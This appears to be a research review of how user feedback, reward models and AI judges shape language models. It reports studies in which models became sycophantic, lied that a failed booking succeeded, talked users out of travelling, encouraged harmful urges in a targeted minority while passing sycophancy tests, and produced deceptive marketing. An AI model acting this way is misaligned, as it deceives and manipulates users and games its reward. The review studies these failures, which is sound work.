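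The best-known case of training on user feedback is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

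The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

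OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of how much each change contributed. The episode therefore doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone made the model sycophantic, or how much weight they could safely be given.

The results of OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, but later called that decision wrong.

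The A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they shared a weakness with the new reward signal. If users like being agreed with, a more agreeable model will do well both in training and in the test. The experts applied a different standard, which may be why they noticed something that the users' reactions did not reveal.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

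### What Meta's assistant learned from Love reactions

Han and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of user feedback better, because they trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to a predicted Love reaction. All three versions also had rewards for safety and helpfulness, and the helpfulness reward came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Meta then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

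| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. With this training, the model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and started ending conversations for no reason, in one case answering gibberish with repeated goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Training therefore made goodbyes almost four times as common.

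The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues found that the two scores generally rose together, so the fall doesn't mean that users prefer unhelpful replies. They suggest that training for one goal leaves less room to improve on another.

The reward model trained on Love reactions was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Users did give Love reactions to answers that seemed correct, but the model had little way to learn from those reactions which answers were correct.

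### Annotators first and users second

Meta took a more cautious approach with the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, and an auxiliary reward came from predictions of users' behaviour. The goal throughout was engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much, so annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were.

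In static annotation, the annotators read a conversation between someone else and a character, then judged the final reply or replies. In interactive annotation, they talked with the character themselves and judged its replies after every turn. Interactive annotation puts a trained, paid person in a user's position, so it falls between an ordinary rating task and a user's thumbs-up.

Interactive judgments were harder to predict than static ones. The last reported reward model chose the same reply as the annotator in 74.6% of static comparisons and 65.0% of interactive ones. On batches collected after its training data, a reward model typically scored 55% to 60% on static comparisons and 50% to 55% on interactive ones. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers attribute this to the changing nature of live conversations. Raters in a conversation may also respond to things that matter only to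 them, which a reward model shared by everyone can't learn.

Meta tried predicting five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, giving a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing a comment. Nie and colleagues judged these predictions unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Delayed feedback:** Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rewarded the concrete answer that followed, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions.
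- **Endings:** Thumbs-up tended to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- **Uneven ratios:** The balance of positive and negative feedback differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- **Earlier turns:** The predictions depended too much on how the user had felt earlier in the conversation.

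Meta used only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up to help choose which of several candidate replies to use as training examples. The four biases come from when and why people click, which persuasion experiments don't measure, and they can arise without anyone being persuaded.

Annotators' preferences also failed as a reward when Meta optimised for them too strongly. On users' prompts, the preference model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but people did not use version 12 more. The researchers now try to keep that figure below 65%. This limit can't be a firm rule, since version 14 reached 68.1% and was among the most successful versions.

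A change in style during training doesn't always come from the raters. When the researchers hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained was imitating earlier turns of the conversation.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied the worst effects such training could have (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors. After training, the chatbot claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the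 user out of travelling.

In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. When only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what it knew about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

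The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training examples. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task it stopped the lies and not the subtler tactic of discouraging the trip.

According to Williams and colleagues, paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas it can adapt to an individual user. They note that annotators lose this protection when they talk with the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did. The same would apply to Meta's interactive annotation.

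The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward harmful replies. It shows what training on feedback from such users can do to a model, but not how common such users are. Simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that affect results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were too polite, and that asking them to be less polite changed the apparent difficulty of 11 out of 18 tasks.

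Later simulations had similar results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

### What real users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

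Approval was also above average where users had clearly come to believe something false. It was well below average where they had gone against their own values by acting on the AI's words or judgments, and they often expressed regret in these conversations. Someone who sends a message that Claude drafted and is then rejected knows within hours that something went wrong, whereas someone who now believes a conspiracy theory hasn't noticed a problem. User feedback therefore seems able to correct bad advice when the consequences arrive before the conversation ends, but much less able to correct a persuasive falsehood. But conversations with clear consequences were rare, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

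These conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the change was in Claude, its users or the people who leave feedback. For instance, if a model makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave feedback about mistakes, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback.

The researchers also tested a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses in training. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often this behaviour occurred, so the model neither shared the apparent leaning of the raw user ratings nor corrected it. The test used artificial prompts that the researchers had selected to provoke the behaviour.

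Giving more weight to the long term, as OpenAI promised, is also difficult. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried to get more users to return to Ash, a mental health chatbot. Choosing replies for their predicted effect on return visits achieved little, because a single reply rarely makes much difference to whether someone returns. Choosing replies only for how likely the user was to agree with them achieved 95% of the predicted gain from the researchers' best combination of signals.

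With that shortcut, users in the simulated conversations showed fewer signs of distress but also wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were confiding less rather than feeling better. The final version balanced 26 signals, including insight and complaints, and more people came back in a test with real users. But people may return because the chatbot helped or because they have come to depend on it, and Zhu and colleagues could not measure changes in symptoms at that scale.

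### Public votes between anonymous models

Votes on Chatbot Arena and similar websites fall between thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and annotation. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to the Arena writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

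Like other users, Arena voters are untrained, unpaid and free to use their own criteria. But they compare two answers, so any persuasiveness the answers share cancels out, as it does for annotators, and they can't favour a model for its reputation. They also have less at stake than other users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) notes that people come to the Arena to evaluate models, whereas those in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, had everyday tasks to do. Arena conversations are shorter and contain more odd or poorly defined requests.

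Style affects these votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisation that ran the Arena reported that its ranking changed once it controlled for length and formatting. The method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (r_A - r_B) + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)$$

Here $P$ is the chance that A wins, $r$ is a model's score, $z$ lists the style features of an answer, such as its length and the number of headings, list items and bold phrases, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each feature. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the Arena's leaderboard has made this adjustment by default since May 2025. *RSI Arena*'s own voters also preferred longer and more formatted answers.

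LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also examined tone. Positive answers did better than neutral or negative ones, but length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.24. One extra unit of length on the study's scale would turn an even vote into about 56 to 44. The pattern is a little different in French. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning.

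As with the clinicians' preferences, these correlations can't show whether a long answer won because it was thorough or only because it looked thorough. If it was thorough, the adjustment takes away credit the model deserved. The adjustment also changes only the ranking, not the votes, so a company that trains on the raw votes, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reward models, still rewards whatever style the voters liked.

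### What users know that annotators don't

The product is for its users, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share users' priorities. Users also bring a wide range of real problems, and they know what they meant by a question. An annotator has to guess whether a stranger who asked for "something short" wanted a sentence or a page.

User feedback is especially useful for identifying bad responses. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means there was a problem. Persuasive wording is less of a worry here, because someone who clicks thumbs-down has evidently not been persuaded. But a thumbs-down doesn't explain what was wrong, and sometimes the model did the right thing. *WildReward* (2026) found that users object to correct refusals of dangerous requests, and Meta's predictor of Love reactions also penalised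 valid refusals. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that an answer was right, since people convinced by a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

Written complaints contain more information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports an experiment in which models revised flawed replies from real conversations, with and without the user's comment. A large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, and a small model did so in 53% and 26%. An AI judge decided whether each problem had been resolved, and it agreed only weakly with human checks on these conversations. The judge assessed whether the revision did what the user asked, which is not always the same as being right.

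In a second test, the researchers planted the errors themselves. For example, they deleted the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. Simulated comments raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. A user who ran the command would discover this kind of error immediately, while an annotator with only a minute to check it could easily miss it.

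## AI judges and reward models compared with human raters

Much of today's reward signal comes from models rather than people, so findings about human persuasion matter less if models have different weaknesses. Direct comparisons show that models and people are susceptible to different things. AI judges give more credit than people do to an argument for a wrong answer, but are less influenced by who supposedly wrote a text. The comparisons don't show that either group is more susceptible overall.

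### How each produces a score

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt. According to Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, it receives the criteria, the output or outputs to assess and sometimes a reference answer. It writes a verdict, such as a score or a ranking, and often an explanation. A company can change the criteria by changing the prompt, but Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges often apply their own reading of a criterion and that they confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. This confusion resembles the halo effect in people.

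A reward model outputs only a score, based on whatever patterns distinguished the chosen answers from the rejected ones in its training data.

### Where a weakness can come from

Shapira and colleagues point out that if annotators favour replies that share the user's opinion, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in itself, even when the data cover both sides of an issue. The preference for agreement seems to be uneven, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

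A reward model can also inherit a weakness from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom". The difference between the two families persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. These differences concern values rather than susceptibility to persuasion, but they show that the preference labels don't fully determine a reward model's scores.

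Most AI judges are chatbots, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that training on preferences plays only a secondary role in chatbots' sycophancy. An AI judge has usually been through such training, so its verdicts alone can't show whether a weakness came from that training or from something else.

How often a reward model favors a user's wrong answer seems to depend on both its training and its size. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added a user's wrong suggestion to exam-style questions that reward models had scored correctly. Of two Llama-based reward models with 8 billion parameters, one then favored the suggested answer 50.0% of the time and the other 23.9%. Among one developer's Qwen-based models, the rate was 34.6% with 0.6 billion parameters and 21.9% with 8 billion.

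### Human weaknesses that models lack

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and if it rates each answer in a new session, the same program rates the thousandth under the same conditions as the first. It also isn't paid by speed, has no party to defend and has no decision of its own that depends on the answer. Findings about hurried annotators or partisan survey answers therefore don't carry over directly to AI judges.

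Keeping no record of earlier sessions also has a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became warier after catching an AI arguing for a wrong answer, but a judge without such a record can't do that.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes self-enhancement bias, in which a model favours its own outputs. This is the closest thing an AI judge has to a personal stake. The effects of length, confident wording, agreement and plausible explanations on human raters are more likely to have counterparts in AI judges, because these are features of the text itself.

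### Fourteen judges and a plausible explanation

In October 2026, Cai and colleagues tested whether an explanation changes an AI judge's verdict when the answer stays the same. The judges were 14 models that can read images. Each saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The pictures were medical images, charts, and scenes that tend to make models report things that aren't there. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, all from GPT-5.4 mini.

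The same model wrote three kinds of explanation, each 80 to 100 words long: the reasoning it had produced along with the answer, a plain justification written afterwards, and a deliberately persuasive argument. The table gives average acceptance rates, with separate figures for the six closed models, which companies offer only as a service, and the eight open models, which anyone can download.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted, all judges | Wrong answers accepted, all judges | Wrong answers accepted, closed models | Wrong answers accepted, open models |
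|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | 62.6% | 53.9% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 64.1% | 75.0% |
| Reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | 67.2% | 74.6% |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 74.1% |

Explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges also accepted more right answers. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved by about 0.4 towards acceptance, with no clear change in discriminability. A judge even accepted 36% to 39% of the answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation.

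Two control conditions indicate that an explanation has to support the answer in question to make judges more likely to accept it. When the answer came with generic text about having examined the image carefully, which could have accompanied any answer, the judges became slightly stricter. When the researchers instead attached the reasoning for a different question from the same field, all 14 judges became much stricter, and the share of right answers they rejected rose by 30.7 points.

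On average, explanations written to persuade were no better at swaying AI judges than plain justifications. Explanations that other models rated as having more persuasive rhetoric were also no more effective than those with less. A company can't protect its AI judges only by screening out manipulative language, because honest but mistaken explanations mislead them just as much.

Replacing the images with blanks usually made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they were making at least some use of the pictures. The problem also appeared on easier questions. On 70 questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves 93.2% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

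The gap between open and closed models is large, but it may have more to do with size than with openness. The open models had only 2 to 32 billion parameters. A plain justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 40 points in the smallest Qwen model and by 18 in the largest, although the Gemma models showed no such steady trend. Closed models also had less room to get worse. For example, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 82% of wrong answers even without an explanation. Two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna rejected fewer on a second dataset.

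Cai and colleagues ran the closed judges with as little reasoning as the companies' software allows, so more reasoning might improve their verdicts. But in a separate test, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers even when judges had to reason first. Telling judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer before assessing the proposed answer, helped on average but not for every model.

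No people judged these answers, so the study can't show whether AI judges are easier to mislead than people. The effect of about 0.4 is close to the shift calculated earlier for the quiz takers who argued with Claude. But the quiz takers had a conversation and no picture to check, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### The same arguments shown to people and models

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) directly compared human raters with language models in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 common-sense questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write short arguments for and against every answer. Prolific participants and 17 language models then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. The table shows how far the arguments moved the average rating on the two sets of questions.

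| Change in rating | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, argument for it | +0.47 and +0.45 | +0.88 and +1.03 | +0.82 and +0.92 |
| Right answer, argument for it | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.26 and +0.25 | +0.42 and +0.31 |
| Right answer, argument against it | −1.39 and −1.08 | −1.70 and −1.74 | −1.09 and −1.21 |

An argument for a wrong answer moved the models about twice as far as it moved people. If a company scores answers one at a time, this result is a reason to expect AI judges to approve more wrong answers than human annotators would.

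The second row shows that people trusted a right answer less after reading an argument for it, which affects comparisons between two answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument that something obvious is plausible makes readers wonder whether it is obvious. When both answers came with a supporting argument, the right answer's lead over the wrong one shrank by 0.73 and 0.89 points for people, 0.62 and 0.78 for OpenAI's models, and 0.40 and 0.61 for the other models. All three groups lost between 36% and 49% of the original lead, so by this measure the models were no easier to mislead than people.

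People's ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, which may account for some of the change. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-4.5 and o3-mini. People have a lifetime of practice at common sense, so the comparison might favour the models more on a technical subject.

### Style and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models respond to five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they produced 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges evaluated each pair.

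Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed with people least on list formatting (about 15%) and most on jargon and vagueness (more than 50%). On average, people slightly disliked these features, while a strong reward model clearly favoured them.

A reward model can acquire a weakness that its annotators don't have, such as a preference for jargon. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical terms. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to answers and changed little else, people didn't favour the versions with jargon, but the reward models did. Further training on examples in which the jargon-filled answer is rejected reduced the disagreement between the models and people by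 17 points.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns, however, that correcting a reward model for length can shift training towards other features that accompany quality, most likely sycophancy and confident wording.

The AI judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did overall, but disagreed with people on about 40% of the individual pairs.

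*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that both people and a reward model sometimes preferred sycophantic replies to truthful ones. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and paired a truthful reply with a convincing one that agreed with the user. When the truthful reply only corrected the user, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply 95% of the time. When the truthful reply also explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for explained answers over unexplained ones.

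Crowdworkers without internet access compared the sycophantic replies with the truthful replies that included an explanation. They too usually preferred the truthful replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under an earlier reward model, so these replies were much more convincing than a typical wrong answer.

### Confidence and source

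AI judges can also penalise answers for expressing uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a reference answer and asked whether a model's answer was correct. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in neutral wording, but only 47.8% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". For the larger Llama 3 70B, acceptance fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human raters judged answers by whether they were correct, regardless of how certain they sounded.

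This seems to conflict with the finding by Hosking and colleagues that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive texts. But those crowdworkers had to look up facts themselves, and wording is easy to ignore when a reference answer is provided. Llama 3 8B also accepted slightly fewer correct answers when they contained confident phrases, so the judge's main bias was against doubt rather than in favour of confidence.

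Author labels affected people's ratings more than models' ratings in one experiment. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. Everyone saw the same comments, but the stated author varied. People rated the logic of the fallacious comments at about 3.4 out of 5 when they were labeled as written by a human, with or without AI assistance, and at 2.4 when they had no label. The label made little difference to the ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

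But the models weren't better than people at judging logic. People who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, compared with 1.2 points for Gemini and about 0.7 for the other two models. A company could avoid source bias and keep people's judgment of logic by using human raters and hiding the source from them.

AI judges that resist source labels may still respond to other signs of authority. Chen and colleagues (2024), cited by Nahar and colleagues, found that authority cues could sway both people and AI judges. They also described a "beauty bias", a preference for attractive presentation whether or not the content is valid. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including authority, appearance and assertive wording, and found that even strong models remained highly susceptible to several.

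### Telling an AI judge that it chose the other answer

Wu's human participants did not flag 91% of swapped choices. Wu also ran a related test on 15 AI judges. After a model had chosen between two replies and given its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

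The models had an advantage because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas people saw only the swapped reply. When Wu had the models give their choice without reasons, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it.

Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but called the other reply much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched to it 91.4% of the time. No people faced the same request, so the result can't be compared with human conformity. This effect also matters little in most training, where a judge gives a single verdict on finished answers, though it would matter more if the model being judged could reply.

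### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

To see how mistaken labels affect a reward model, Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Bai and colleagues' dataset. Wu then measured how much higher, on average, the reward model scored preferred replies than rejected ones. This gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were wrong for one with 2 billion.

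The damage hardly showed in the usual quality check, accuracy on test pairs, which fell by only 0.9 points for the smaller model when 10% of labels were wrong. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 replies. When half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information in them, the chosen replies were no better than random ones, but the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

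A smaller lead can be correct. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 88% of the time, which is a lead of two points in the Bradley–Terry formula. If 16.3% of the labels are then swapped, A wins about 76% of the time and its lead falls to 1.1 points. The reward model still ranks A first, and the smaller lead correctly reflects the less decisive labels. The main drawback is that the reward now has less weight against the penalty for departing from the original model.

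Which labels are wrong also matters. In two further tests, Wu swapped 30% of the labels. Swapping those on the pairs with the clearest difference in score left the reward largely intact, but swapping those on the closest pairs removed nearly all of it. Persuasive wording probably changes labels mostly in close cases, where annotators are least sure, so the tolerance for random mistakes may overstate the tolerance for mistakes caused by persuasion.

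Persuasion also differs from random swapping in that its errors all favour the same kind of answer. According to Shapira and colleagues' theory, training can greatly amplify even a slight preference for agreement, so a reward model can withstand many random mistakes and still pass on a small but consistent bias. Random mistakes may even strengthen such a bias. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were swapped.
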